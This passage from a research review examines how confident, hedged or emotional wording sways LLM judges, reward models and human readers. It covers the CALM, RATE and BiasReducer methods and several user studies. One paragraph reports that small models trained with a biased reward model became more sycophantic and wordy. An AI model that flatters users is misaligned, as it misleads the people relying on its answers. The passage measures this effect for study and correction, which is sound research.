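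*Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (Zhou, Resck and colleagues, 2026) used professionally translated answers in 23 languages and found that pointwise scores vary with the language of the answer. Prompted judges' scores for the same content differed by about 0.4 to 0.5 points on a five-point scale, with Hindi among the highest and Italian, French and Spanish among the lowest. Pairwise accuracy was still often above 90%, because a bonus for Hindi raises both answers in a Hindi pair and cancels out. With one pass mark for all languages, the share of answers that reward models accepted differed by up to 43 percentage points between languages. PolyJudge-Uncertain avoids this problem when it compares hedged and assertive answers in the same language, but its near-perfect pass rates do not show that a judge would score the four varieties alike on a finer scale.

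### How far the results extend

The final run used only one judge, GPT-4o-mini, and one prompt. In EMBER, the effect of doubt varied widely between judges, so the absence of a penalty in one model's pointwise scores is weak evidence about other models. The pairwise preference could also vary. On Jeong and colleagues' misleading pairs, GPT-4o-mini lost 10.0 points when it compared answers, while the larger GPT-4o lost only 1.9.

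Short factual questions also favour plain statements. Datta and Baitalik acknowledge that an assertive answer may be closer to the form the task requires, so they do not claim a general bias against hedging. As in EMBER, the judge may also have been reacting to the added words rather than the doubt. The preference might weaken or even reverse in a long medical explanation, where a careful writer would mention uncertainty.

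The third row of the table probably looks better than it would in ordinary use, because the reference answer made it easy for the judge to see that the assertive answer was false. Tripathi and colleagues tested a harder case, in which the judge had to work out which answer broke the formatting rules. Making the rule-breaking answer more assertive sharply lowered pairwise accuracy when that answer broke one or two of the three rules, while accuracy based on separate scores stayed stable. So a preference that only breaks ties when the error is obvious can decide the result when the error is harder to see.

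## Rewriting whole answers to change their tone, and correcting for what the rewriter also changes

An experimenter can add or remove a hedge without rewriting the rest of an answer. Making a calm explanation sound angry means changing words throughout, so experimenters usually leave that job to a language model. The model also tends to make unintended changes, for instance to spelling, length and layout.

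### The same answers in four emotions

CALM, Ye and colleagues' framework for testing LLM judges, covers twelve biases, including a preference for some emotional tones over others. The tone test uses 500 questions, 300 in mathematics and the rest from a set of school questions. For each question, GPT-4-Turbo wrote a better and a worse answer. Both had to be correct, complete and about equally long, but the worse one had to be less clear, coherent and satisfying. A judge chose between them. GPT-4-Turbo then rewrote one answer to sound cheerful, sad, angry or fearful, with instructions to keep the content, length and conclusion, and the judge chose again.

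Each judge gets a robustness rate, the share of pairs on which its verdict stays the same after the rewrite (100% minus the verdict switch rate). On a repeat with nothing rewritten, the six judges kept 97.0% to 99.9% of their verdicts. After the emotional rewrites, they kept 65.1% (Qwen2-72B) to 80.4% (GPT-3.5-turbo).

Those last two figures are averages over eight conditions, in which either the better or the worse answer had one of four emotional tones. The table gives the percentage of verdicts that changed in each condition.

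| Tone | GPT-3.5-turbo, better answer rewritten | GPT-4o, better answer rewritten | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, better answer rewritten | Six judges, better answer rewritten | Six judges, worse answer rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheerful | 19.7 | 27.3 | 39.1 | 28.1 | 8.0 |
| Sad | 34.1 | 65.7 | 74.1 | 64.3 | 6.3 |
| Angry | 36.1 | 75.7 | 74.4 | 63.9 | 5.0 |
| Fearful | 36.1 | 64.5 | 74.0 | 66.4 | 5.5 |

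When the better answer became sad, angry or fearful, about two thirds of the verdicts changed. The judges had to choose one of the two answers, so a changed verdict was a switch to the other answer, presumably the worse one in most pairs. GPT-4o's overall robustness rate of 69.9% is the average of 41.7% when the better answer was emotional and 98.2% when the worse one was. Ye and colleagues name fear as the most disruptive tone, but the three negative tones hardly differ on average, and for GPT-4o anger was the most disruptive.

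Whether this is a bias depends on what the judge was supposed to assess. The prompt told judges to consider helpfulness and to ignore order, length and names, but it did not mention tone. A judge could reasonably find an angry answer less helpful.

One published example also shows how hard it is to change only the tone. The question was whether "laughter" would appear on a dictionary page with the guide words "lever" and "litter". Claude 3.5 Sonnet at first preferred a plain answer to a chatty one, then switched when the plain answer became angry, because its tone was "confrontational and condescending". The angry version is almost exactly as long as the original (70 words compared with 69). But it also says "obviously", "clearly" and "common sense", none of which were there before, so the rewrite made the answer sound more certain as well as angrier. (Both versions also state that "laughter"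 comes after "litter" in the alphabet. It comes before "lever", but Claude called the answer accurate both times.)

Ye and colleagues had five students with experience in language processing check the rewrites. The students found the intended emotion in 98.4% to 100% of the rewrites and no unintended bias in 93.0% to 97.4%, depending on the tone and on which answer had changed. This check rules out gross failures, but a student could easily approve a rewrite whose only unintended change was an added "obviously" and "clearly".

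The cheerful rewrites provide a rough control. If rewriting alone made answers lose, cheerful rewrites should have changed about as many verdicts as angry ones. They changed fewer than half as many, so most of the effect of the angry rewrites probably comes from the anger itself or from things that go with it, like the added certainty.

### What else a rewriter changes

GPT-4-Turbo had written the original CALM answers, so it had few mistakes to correct when it rewrote them. Answers written by people contain more mistakes. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2025) told GPT-4o to rewrite film reviews, forum posts and chatbot answers to change one feature, such as sentiment or length, and to "change *nothing* else", but it also corrected typos almost every time.

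One forum post on the history of first-person shooter games had no capital letters. GPT-4o was asked only to make it longer but also tidied it up, and the reward model's score rose by 0.038. When GPT-4o shortened the tidy version, the score fell by only 0.007, so most of the original gain was not due to length.

In other cases the rewrite changed the meaning. A chatbot had replied that it was not sure what a user meant by "task rabbit" and asked for clarification. Told to make this reply more positive, GPT-4o wrote one that began "Certainly!" and explained that Task Rabbit is a service for finding people to do odd jobs. The instruction concerned only sentiment, but the rewrite also turned an admission of ignorance into a confident answer. GPT-4o also tended to answer texts phrased as questions instead of rewriting them, until an instruction not to was added to the prompt.

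Some texts have no version with the opposite feature. A neutral question about folding clothes has no sentiment to reverse, and two rewrites turned it into a question about whether the user wanted the clothes "annoyingly the same size" or "frustratingly square". Reber and colleagues read samples to look for such cases and kept only datasets where the feature made sense throughout.

Reading samples is a good way to check that the intended feature changed, but it can easily miss other changes. Reber and colleagues therefore added a numerical check, in which GPT-4o reversed the sentiment of chatbot answers and then reversed it back. If the rewriting had changed only the sentiment, the reward model's scores after two reversals should follow the same distribution as its scores for the original answers. They didn't, so the rewriting had also changed something else that affected the scores.

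### Three ways to estimate one effect

RATE stands for Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimator. It turns the check into a correction. Let *R*(*x*, *y*) be the score that a reward model gives to answer *y* to question *x*, and let *W* be 1 if the answer has the feature under study and 0 if it does not. The feature could be confident wording. *Y*(1) and *Y*(0) are two versions of an answer that differ in this feature and nothing else. The average treatment effect is the mean difference between their scores:

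ATE = E[*R*(*X*, *Y*(1)) − *R*(*X*, *Y*(0))]

E stands for the average over all questions and answers. The difficulty is that a dataset contains only one of the two versions of any answer.

The naive estimate ignores this and compares different answers:

naive estimate = mean score of answers with *W* = 1 − mean score of answers with *W* = 0

It therefore includes the effect of anything that tends to go with the feature, such as length or accuracy.

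The single-rewrite estimate has a language model produce the missing version. Write Re(*y*, 0) for the answer after the model has removed the feature and Re(*y*, 1) for the answer after the model has added it. Each answer then contributes one difference:

- if *W* = 1: *R*(*x*, *y*) − *R*(*x*, Re(*y*, 0))
- if *W* = 0: *R*(*x*, Re(*y*, 1)) − *R*(*x*, *y*)

The estimate is the average of these differences. It compares an original with a rewrite, so it includes the effect of every change the rewriting makes to the text.

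RATE never uses the original's score. It compares the rewrite with a rewrite of that rewrite:

- if *W* = 1: *R*(*x*, Re(Re(*y*, 0), 1)) − *R*(*x*, Re(*y*, 0))
- if *W* = 0: *R*(*x*, Re(*y*, 1)) − *R*(*x*, Re(Re(*y*, 1), 0))

Both texts in each comparison have now been through the rewriter. Suppose that a reward model adds 1 point for confident wording and 2 points for clean spelling, and that the rewriter always corrects typos. A confident answer with typos might then get these scores:

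| Version | Wording | Typos | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Confident | Yes | 5 |
| Rewrite | Hedged | No | 6 |
| Rewrite of the rewrite | Confident | No | 7 |

The single-rewrite difference is 5 − 6 = −1, which wrongly suggests that confidence lowers the reward model's score. RATE's difference is 7 − 6 = 1, which is correct. The 2 points for spelling are in both scores that RATE uses, so they cancel.

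The error from single rewriting depends on the direction of the rewrite. A hedged original with typos would score 4, its confident rewrite 7, and the hedged rewrite of that 6. Single rewriting would give a difference of 7 − 4 = 3, which is 2 too high, whereas in the previous example it was 2 too low. If a dataset had equal numbers of confident and hedged originals, with typos equally common in both, these errors would cancel and single rewriting would give the right average. They would not cancel in a matched answer set that only adds hedges to confident answers.

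Macharla Vasu and colleagues similarly cancelled out the effect of general tidying by comparing two rewrites of each paper with each other, since the tidying affected both.

Reber and colleagues also report the effect separately for answers that originally had the feature and for those that did not. A reward model's score might fall more when a confident answer is made hesitant than it rises when a hesitant answer is made confident. The overall estimate weights the two effects by the number of answers of each kind.

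Their reasoning also applies to evaluators that compare two answers, so it could be used with CALM. GPT-4-Turbo would rewrite each angry answer to be calm again, and the judge would compare that version with the rival answer. If the calm rewrite won as often as the original had, rewriting alone would not explain the angry answers' losses.

### When the errors cancel

Reber and colleagues prove that RATE's estimate is unbiased, meaning correct on average, and that it approaches the true effect as the dataset grows. They divide an answer's features into three groups: *W* is the target feature, *Z* is everything that rewriting never affects, such as the topic, and *ξ* (xi) is the other features it might affect, such as spelling. The proof relies on two main assumptions.

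The first is that the rewriter's errors do not depend on the direction of the rewrite. After any rewrite, *ξ* follows the same probability distribution, whether the rewriter was adding the feature or removing it. Its changes can vary, as long as each is equally likely in both directions. The proof also uses the same distribution for the first and second rewrites, so errors must not build up. A rewriter that cut a tenth of the text on every pass would violate this.

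The second assumption is that errors add to the score without interacting with anything else, so that the score splits into two parts:

*R*(*x*, *y*) = *A*(*x*, *W*, *Z*) + *B*(*x*, *ξ*)

Under both assumptions, the expected difference between the two rewrites is

[*A*(*x*, 1, *Z*) + E *B*(*x*, *ξ*)] − [*A*(*x*, 0, *Z*) + E *B*(*x*, *ξ*)] = *A*(*x*, 1, *Z*) − *A*(*x*, 0, *Z*)

The *B* terms have the same average, so they cancel, leaving the effect of the target feature. Reber and colleagues present the assumptions as sufficient conditions, to show that imperfect rewrites can give a correct answer. They do not claim that every rewriter and reward model meets them.

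Changing confidence could easily break the first assumption. Hedging usually adds words, so the hedged rewrite will tend to be longer, whichever version is written first. RATE would count any effect of that extra length as an effect of confidence. Hedging can also make a fact less precise. If a rewriter turns "53" into "a number in the low fifties", a second rewrite that restores the confident tone may not restore the number.

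The second assumption fails if the reward model's response to confidence depends on something the rewriter changed. Suppose the rewriter turns paragraphs into bullets, and the reward model adds 2 points for bullets in a confident answer but only 1 in a hedged answer. RATE's estimate is then 1 point higher than the effect of confidence on the original paragraphs. The estimate is still correct for bulleted text, but the experimenter may have wanted to know the effect on paragraphs.

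Interactions with features that rewriting never changes are harmless, because *A* can combine *W* and *Z* in any way. For instance, a reward model can reward confidence more in correct answers than in incorrect ones, as long as the rewriter never changes whether an answer is correct.

One of the published samples shows how badly lost details can distort the result. The original summarized a conversation about treatments for anxiety, especially medication. GPT-4o, asked to make it less helpful, reduced it to "There are pills and talking." Asked to make that helpful again, it asked the user for more information about pills. The reward model scored the original 0.164, the first rewrite 0.047 and the second 0.040. Comparing the original with the first rewrite puts the effect of helpfulness at 0.117. RATE, which compares the two rewrites, puts it at −0.007, which would mean that the reward model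 scores helpful answers slightly lower. RATE's estimate is worse here because the first rewrite removed the content that made the original helpful, and the second could not restore it.

### Tests with a known answer

Reber and colleagues tested RATE on a feature whose true effect they already knew. They chose whether a film review starts with a vowel, which should not affect any reward model's score. They then added typos only to the reviews that started with a vowel, and had GPT-4o rewrite each review to start with a consonant if it had started with a vowel, and vice versa.

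One review with typos in 30% of its words scored −7.6. GPT-4o removed the initial vowel by changing the opening from "It wsa great to see" to "Great to see", but it also corrected the spelling, and the score rose to −5.6. Changing the opening back to "It was great to see" left the score at −5.6. Comparing the original with the first rewrite gives the initial vowel an effect of −7.6 − (−5.6) = −2.0, whereas RATE compares the two rewrites and gives an effect of zero.

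The averages followed the same pattern. As Reber and colleagues increased the share of misspelt words, the naive and single-rewrite estimates moved further from zero, while RATE's estimate stayed close to it. But this is nearly an ideal case for the method. GPT-4o corrects typos in almost every rewrite, whatever the rewrite's direction, so the setup nearly guarantees the first assumption.

The second test replaced the reward model with DistilBERT, a small model trained to tell positive reviews from negative ones. Its output should depend on sentiment, so the true effect of length should be close to zero. Reber and colleagues drew samples of just over 9,000 reviews in which length and sentiment were increasingly linked. In the first sample, half of the positive reviews and half of the negative ones were long. In the last, every positive review was long and every negative one was short.

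As the link grew stronger, the naive estimate rose steeply because it included the effect of sentiment in the effect of length. The single-rewrite estimate stayed near zero but became steadily more negative, while the RATE estimate stayed near zero and hardly changed. This is a harder test of the first assumption than the typos were, because lengthening and shortening are opposite operations that could well produce different errors.

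A third test concerned the effect of helpfulness on a reward model's scores. The true effect is unknown, but it should not depend on which answers are in the sample. Reber and colleagues used samples in which helpful answers were increasingly likely to be complex as well. The naive estimate grew across these samples, while RATE's changed much less. The naive estimate must therefore have been wrong for at least some samples, though RATE's could also be wrong despite being more stable.

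### A smaller length bias

Reber and colleagues then applied RATE to leading reward models. They found that the naive estimates were much larger than RATE's for length, complexity and helpfulness, but smaller for sentiment. They suggest that the well-known "length bias" of reward models may be mainly an artefact of naive evaluation.

One sample answer explains why shaking your limbs feels good after stretching. The reward model gave the original 0.113, GPT-4o's longer rewrite 0.127, and GPT-4o's shortened version of that rewrite 0.138. Comparing the original with the longer rewrite suggests that the model rewards length, but it scored the shorter of the two rewrites higher.

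The two estimates also measure somewhat different things. Answers that were longer when first written often contain more information, which is a good reason for a reward model to score them higher. A rewriter told to lengthen an answer and change nothing else can only spread the same information over more words. RATE therefore comes closer to measuring the reward for padding, which is what most people mean by length bias.

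The correction also affects claims to have fixed a bias. The company NCSOFT trained a reward model to remove several biases, including length bias, from an earlier model. By RATE's estimate, the improvement on length was smaller than it had seemed, and the new model may have started to penalise complexity.

Rewriting 25,000 film reviews twice each with a 2024 version of GPT-4o cost about $60, or roughly a quarter of a cent per review, so expense is hardly a reason to rewrite an answer only once.

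### Learning the rewriting errors separately

RATE measures a bias but does not reduce it. In *BIASREDUCER* (September 2026), Liu, Miao and colleagues use rewrites to reduce biases in reward models, and they train their system to recognise the traces the rewriter leaves. In *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026), Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida do without rewrites by finding and suppressing neurons that track countable features such as exclamation marks.

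Like the method of Fein and colleagues, BiasReducer works on the list of numbers *h* that a reward model computes for each answer. The reward is a weighted sum of those numbers plus a constant, *w* · *h* + *b*, and BiasReducer changes only the weights *w*. To choose the new weights, it first trains a small network that represents the difference between two answers' lists as separate coordinates. Seven coordinates stand for length, verbosity, formatting, emoji and exclamation marks, confidence, hedging and sycophancy (flattering the user or agreeing too readily). An eighth stands for rewriting artefacts, and the rest have no assigned meaning.

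The network learns what each coordinate should represent in two ways. One is from ordinary pairs of answers, in which a program measures the feature, for instance by counting words. The other is from rewrites that deliberately raise or lower a feature. For confidence, there are rewrites in both directions. If *c* is the change in *h* that comes from added confidence and *e* is the change that comes from rewriting as such, then

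- making an answer more confident changes *h* by *c* + *e*
- making an answer less confident changes *h* by −*c* + *e*

Half the sum of the two changes is *e*, and half the difference is *c*. The network uses the same logic to separate *e* from *c*, though it doesn't calculate them directly. It pools rewrites in both directions, trains the artefact coordinate to respond to what they share, and then leaves that coordinate out when it changes the reward model. For verbosity and emoji, Liu and colleagues instead subtract the effect of a matched control rewrite.

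The separation depends on RATE's assumption that *e* is the same in both directions. If hedging always makes answers longer, the extra length looks like part of *c*. The hedging coordinate comes only from ordinary pairs, not rewrites, so hedged answers may differ from unhedged ones in many other ways.

For each feature, BiasReducer then finds the direction *C* in which *h* varies with that feature's coordinate, and reduces the weight that the reward model gives to it:

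*w*′ = *w* − λ [(*w* · *C*) / (*C* · *C*)] *C*

With λ = 1, this removes the direction completely. Fein and colleagues' formula changes *h* where this one changes *w*, but the two give identical rewards for the same direction. BiasReducer also adjusts the strength, λ, for each feature. It tests twelve values from 0.125 to 2 and keeps the one that changes the rewards most without lowering accuracy on held-out preference data by more than two percentage points.

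It also selects which features to correct in each new dataset. It ranks features by how strongly the rewards vary with them and by how much correcting for them would change the rewards, then applies up to four corrections. The selection does not use data on which answers people preferred.

Liu and colleagues tested the method on five reward models and three benchmarks. The table gives the average percentage of pairs in which the reward model scored the preferred answer higher. The middle column shows results for the stronger of two methods that retrain the reward model.

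| Benchmark | Original | Retrained | BiasReducer |
|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench-Hard | 52.5 | 56.8 | 60.8 |
| Arena-StyleConflict | 32.8 | 37.6 | 50.8 |
| JudgeBiasBench | 67.0 | 71.6 | 73.9 |

All three benchmarks concentrate on cases where style and quality conflict, so the gains are larger than one should expect on ordinary answers. Arena-StyleConflict contains only pairs in which people rejected an answer that was at least 30% longer than the one they preferred and had at least as much formatting. The original models scored far below the 50% expected from random guessing because they kept choosing the longer answer. After correction, they scored about 50%.

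The results also provide little evidence about confidence in particular. JudgeBiasBench has a section on assertiveness, but Liu and colleagues report only the average over all seven sections. For one of the reward models on Arena-StyleConflict, they report that BiasReducer chose to correct length with λ = 1.5 and formatting with λ = 1, but confidence with only λ = 0.25.

Learning the artefacts separately helped on average, but not consistently. Without that part of the training, the average gains fell from 8.3 to 6.7 points on RM-Bench-Hard, from 18.0 to 15.3 on Arena-StyleConflict and from 6.9 to 6.1 on JudgeBiasBench. It helped in nine of the fifteen combinations of model and benchmark. Two of the five reward models did better with it on all three benchmarks, but one did better without it on all three. The rewrites may have left few traces that affected some of these reward models' scores,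 or a single coordinate may be too simple to capture those traces.

Liu and colleagues also used one corrected reward model to train two small language models, and had Claude Sonnet 5 assess their answers to 100 new prompts. Training Qwen3-4B with the original reward model raised the share of needlessly wordy answers from 53% to 74%, and the average length from 274 to 331 words. With the corrected one, 58% of answers were needlessly wordy, the average length was 285 words, and the average quality rating was slightly higher (4.53 out of 10 compared with 4.29). For Llama-3.2-3B, quality was nearly the same with either reward model, but 11 of the 100 answers were sycophantic with the original and 3 with the corrected one. Claude also checked each answer for unsupported confidence, but the published tables don't include the results.

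## Human readers given confident and hesitant answers

If confident wording sways people, it can also bias the reward models trained on their choices and the LLM judges checked against their verdicts. EMBER's small human check found no such effect, but the people judging had a reference answer to compare with. Most people who read an AI's answer don't have one, and experiments without a reference usually find that wording matters.

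### Errors that raters miss in assertive answers

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, had five language models write news summaries, product descriptions and answers to how-to questions. They gave the models hidden instructions to sound either cautious and unfamiliar with the topic or authoritative and persuasive. They also instructed the models to use simple or complex language, and included a baseline with no style instruction. This produced 1,500 answers.

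Three separate groups of crowdworkers, recruited online, then rated the answers. One group scored overall quality from 1 to 5, and another recorded which of seven kinds of error each answer contained. The third rated how assertive and how complex the answers were, and their ratings confirmed that the instructions had changed the tone. The instructions might also have changed how many errors the answers actually contained, so the three researchers marked the errors in 300 answers themselves and used this as the "expert" count.

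The table shows the percentage of answers, excluding refusals, in which each group found an error. "Misstated request" means the answer changed or misrepresented information in the request, such as a fact in the article being summarised.

| Instruction | Factual error, crowdworkers | Factual error, researchers | Misstated request, crowdworkers | Misstated request, researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
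| Sound cautious | 7.1 | 12.5 | 8.5 | 14.6 |
| None | 4.3 | 20.3 | 5.0 | 15.2 |
| Sound authoritative | 2.2 | 24.6 | 2.6 | 19.3 |

Among cautious answers, crowdworkers reported factual errors in more than half as many as the researchers did, but among authoritative answers, they reported errors in less than a tenth as many. The authoritative answers were the most accurate of the three groups by the crowdworkers' count but the least accurate by the researchers' count.

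The instructions changed the content of the answers as well as their tone, so the answers are not a matched set. With no instruction about style, the model Command 52B answered a request for a sloe gin recipe with one that used 500 grams of sloes, 250 grams of sugar and several spices. When instructed to be cautious, it disclaimed any knowledge of sloe gin and explained how to make ordinary gin. The authoritative version was a different recipe, in which the sloes are boiled with sugar and water. The cautious instruction also raised the share of refusals from 3.5% to 24%. With refusals excluded, the remaining cautious answers may cover easier requests. Hosking and colleagues note that these answers also tend to be shorter and make fewer claims that could be wrong.

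The gap between the researchers' and the crowdworkers' counts of factual errors is 17 points larger for authoritative answers than for cautious ones. About 12 of those points come from the researchers finding more errors and only 5 from the crowdworkers finding fewer, which weakens the conclusion that tone hides errors. The researchers' percentages correspond to 6 errors in 48 cautious answers and 14 in 57 authoritative ones, so chance could explain that difference. The kinds of error may also have differed between the two sets, and a wrong quantity in a recipe is harder to notice than a recipe for the wrong drink.

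The counts of misstated requests allow a fairer comparison. The researchers found almost the same rate in the cautious answers (14.6%) as in those with no instruction (15.2%), while the crowdworkers reported 8.5% in the cautious answers and 5.0% in the others. This fits the idea that a hesitant tone makes people suspect more errors, although the texts still differed in other ways.

An earlier part of the same study suggests how this could happen. Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed raters an answer that a model had written for a different request. These answers were off topic but no more likely to be false or to contradict themselves, yet raters reported more factual errors and contradictions in them. The raters seem to have formed an overall impression first and let it influence their judgement of each kind of error. A hesitant answer that makes a poor impression could be rated less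 accurate in the same way.

Hesitant answers make a poorer impression. The assertiveness ratings correlated at 0.68 with the quality scores, which came from different people. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, looked for the same pattern in four preference datasets used to train a reward model. Phrases of doubt appeared in 5.02% of the rejected texts and 4.47% of the preferred ones. Phrases of certainty were also slightly more common in the rejected texts (2.95% compared with 2.72%), so raters preferred plain statements to expressions of either doubt or certainty.

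Zhou and colleagues conclude that human raters are biased against uncertainty. But the texts in those collections are not matched either, and hedged answers are wrong more often, so raters may have rejected some of them for good reason. The reward model was given only the first words of replies to a question about a capital city. Its average score was 4.03 for plain openings such as "It's", 0.82 for openings that expressed certainty and −1.86 for those that expressed doubt. None of the openings named a city, so the scores cannot reflect errors in the answers, although the model may have learned to associate hedges with errors.

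### Three levels of confidence and three lengths

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024), participants saw a question with a model's answer and explanation, and estimated the probability that the answer was correct. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 each answered 350 multiple-choice questions on academic subjects. GPT-4o-mini (which the paper mostly calls GPT-4o) answered 336 trivia questions. The researchers chose questions on which the models' own confidence varied widely, so GPT-3.5 was right only 55% of the time, PaLM 2 50% and GPT-4o-mini 63%.

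Here, a model's own confidence means the probability it assigned internally to its answer, which readers never saw. In the first experiment, 122 people read the explanations the models gave by default. In the second, 179 people read explanations in nine styles, combining three levels of confidence ("not sure", "somewhat sure" and "sure") with three lengths. For GPT-3.5, the long explanations had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34. The shortest versions gave no reasons and had a median of nine words.

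Steyvers and colleagues used two measures. The first is expected calibration error, which compares estimates with actual accuracy. It sorts the *N* estimates into bands, such as 80% to 100%, and then computes

error = Σ (*n* / *N*) × |average estimate − share of answers that were correct|

where *n* is the number of estimates in a band and the sum covers all the bands. If 40% of the estimates fall in a band where people say 90% on average, but only 60% of those answers are right, that band adds 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12. The second measure, discrimination, is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer received a higher estimate than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1.

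| | GPT-3.5 | PaLM 2 | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration error: model's own confidence | 0.104 | 0.154 | 0.141 |
| Calibration error: people, default explanations | 0.264 | 0.291 | 0.165 |
| Calibration error: people, wording follows model's confidence | 0.150 | 0.225 | 0.111 |
| Discrimination: model's own confidence | 0.751 | 0.746 | 0.781 |
| Discrimination: people, default explanations | 0.589 | 0.602 | 0.593 |
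| Discrimination: people, wording follows model's confidence | 0.694 | 0.652 | 0.689 |

People who read the default explanations overestimated the models' accuracy and could barely tell right answers from wrong ones. On the multiple-choice questions, their estimates were off by 26 to 29 percentage points on average, roughly two or more times the error in the models' own confidence.

In the second experiment, readers' estimates rose with each increase in stated confidence for all three models. Longer explanations also raised the estimates but did not make readers better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Discrimination was 0.54 for the long explanations and 0.57 for those with no reasons.

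Length remains a problem in newer studies with human raters. For *JudgmentBench* (2026), researchers took pairs of answers of different quality, regenerated the worse answer in each pair to reverse which was longer, and had raters judge 300 of the new pairs. They estimate that about 66% of the raters' original above-chance preference for the better answers was associated with length.

To see whether honest wording would help, Steyvers and colleagues kept only the estimates from cases where the wording happened to match the model's confidence. In these cases, shown in the rows labelled "wording follows model's confidence", both measures improved for all three models. The improvement is somewhat overstated because the researchers chose the boundaries between low, medium and high confidence to give good results on the same data. When averaged over all the boundaries they tried for GPT-3.5, calibration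 error was 0.203 and discrimination was 0.649, so a little over half of each gain remained.

Most of the nine styles do not form a matched set. To get a hesitant explanation, the researchers asked the model to explain why it was not sure, so it gave reasons for doubt as well as using hesitant wording. One question was what two carts have in common after they collide and stick together, and the correct answer was option A, velocity. In its short, hesitant explanation, GPT-3.5 wrote that the carts might have different velocities and ended by naming option D, so a reader who then doubted answer A was responding to the content.

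The shortest versions avoid this problem, since they contain only "I am sure that the answer is [A]" or "I am not sure that the answer is [A]." But the hesitant version doesn't assert A, and someone who said it might well be about to suggest B. "I'm not sure, but the answer is A" would have kept the claim. Steyvers and colleagues also report one test of the confidence wording per experiment, not one per length, so the size of the effect in the shortest versions alone is hard to judge.

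A third experiment, with 81 people, kept the content closer to fixed by having the models rewrite their default explanations to sound unsure, somewhat sure or very sure. In the published example, the unsure version keeps the original reasoning about the carts and opens with "I am not entirely sure, but I believe". Matching the wording to the model's confidence again improved readers' discrimination, to 0.678 for GPT-3.5 and 0.689 for PaLM 2. The wording therefore almost certainly affected readers' estimates, so invented reasons for doubt don't explain the whole effect.

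### Doubt at the start of a medical answer

Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, changed only the opening of each answer. Their 404 participants answered eight yes-or-no medical questions, and most participants had help from a fictional AI search engine. Its answers, four right and four wrong, came from Microsoft's Copilot and included links to sources. Participants could follow the links or search the web.

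One group saw plain answers, and another had no AI. For the other two groups, half of the answers, chosen at random, expressed doubt, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but it seems to me") for one group or impersonally ("It's not clear, but it seems like") for the other.

| | Plain answers | First-person doubt | Impersonal doubt | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the same answer as the AI | 80.9% | 74.8% | 77.6% | 58.4% |
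| Gave the correct answer | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% | 74.2% |
| Confidence in the AI's answer (1–5) | 3.95 | 3.66 | 3.80 | – |
| Willingness to use the AI (1–5) | 3.25 | 2.91 | 3.36 | – |

When the AI expressed doubt in the first person, people agreed with it less and answered correctly more often. Impersonal doubt had smaller effects, which were not statistically significant. Kim and colleagues conclude that the exact language matters, but their evidence for a difference between the two kinds of doubt is weak, because only willingness to use the AI differed significantly when they compared the two groups directly.

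The gap in agreement between plain and hedged answers was larger in the impersonal group, where people agreed with 84.7% of the plain answers and 70.9% of the hedged ones. In the first-person group, the figures were 79.5% and 73.4%, a difference that could be due to chance.

One explanation is that first-person doubt made people warier of the whole system. People who saw some answers hedged in the first person answered correctly 73.6% of the time when the AI's answer was plain and 75.7% when it was hedged. Both figures are well above the 63.9% for people who saw only plain answers, so the gain in accuracy did not come mainly from the hedged answers. If a hedge on one answer changes how people read the next, comparing hedged and plain answers seen by the same person will understate the effect of hedging.

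The versions were closely but not perfectly matched. The plain answers began with "Yes" or "No", and the doubtful phrase replaced that word in the hedged answers. Participants had to submit a yes or a no, which they could copy from the plain version but had to infer from the rest of the sentence in the hedged one. A hedge that kept the word, such as "I'm not sure, but yes", would have avoided this.

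Hedging also prompted some people to check the answer. In the first-person group, 34.1% said they had done their own web search when the answer was hedged, compared with 23.0% when it was plain. Showing uncertainty does not always lead to more checking. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), marking the uncertainty of relations within the answer reduced web searches and visits to the sources, and marking the uncertainty of individual tokens (words or parts of words) made people agree with the AI more. Readers may take detailed marking as a sign that somebody has already checked the answer.

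### Changing single words in the same reasoning

Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, ran the largest recent experiment that varies tone while keeping content fixed. It used 400 moral scenarios, each with a picture and a short text. GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that can read images, explained step by step whether the behaviour in each scenario was acceptable. The researchers left some explanations intact and altered each of the others by removing a step, adding a contradiction or inventing a detail.

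Word substitutions set the tone of each explanation. Hedged versions used words like "might", "possibly" and "seems", and confident ones used "definitely", "obvious" and "without doubt". Each of the 800 participants saw only one explanation, so nobody could compare tones or guess what the study was about. They said whether the reasoning contained an error, how far they agreed with the verdict and whether they would trust the system with similar judgements.

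| Tone | Reported an error | Agreement (1–7) | Trust (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedged | 50.4% | 3.70 | 2.56 |
| Neutral | 47.0% | 3.85 | 2.70 |
| Confident | 40.5% | 3.78 | 2.70 |

Readers reported fewer errors when the tone was confident, but tone made no significant difference to agreement or trust. With about 267 people per tone, the margin of error on a difference between two tones is around 8 points, so the 10-point difference between hedged and confident wording is probably real, but the 6.5-point difference between neutral and confident wording is less certain. Park and colleagues' statistical model, which accounts for differences between scenarios, finds a significant overall effect of tone.

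People reported an error in 39.4% of the explanations with a missing step, 69.0% of those with a contradiction, 66.3% of those with an invented detail and 15.5% of those with no fault, so some reports were false alarms. The three faulty kinds average about 58%, which is higher than any figure in the table, so the table must include explanations with no fault. Part of the fall from 50.4% to 40.5% could therefore come from fewer false alarms, which would be an improvement. But Park and colleagues found that tone had the largest effect on explanations with a missing step, so confident wording must also have led people to miss some real faults.

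Words such as "might" weaken the claim as well as changing the tone, and a weaker claim should give readers less to object to. Readers objected more to the hedged versions, which suggests that the tone itself affected them and that weakening the claim, if anything, made the measured effect of tone smaller.

The choice of question also matters, because Park and colleagues would have concluded that tone has no effect if they had asked only about trust. Readers who missed a fault trusted the system about as much as readers of the faultless explanations did (3.12 and 3.23 out of 7), whereas those who noticed one rated their trust at 1.99.

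### Why plain wording can persuade more than confidence

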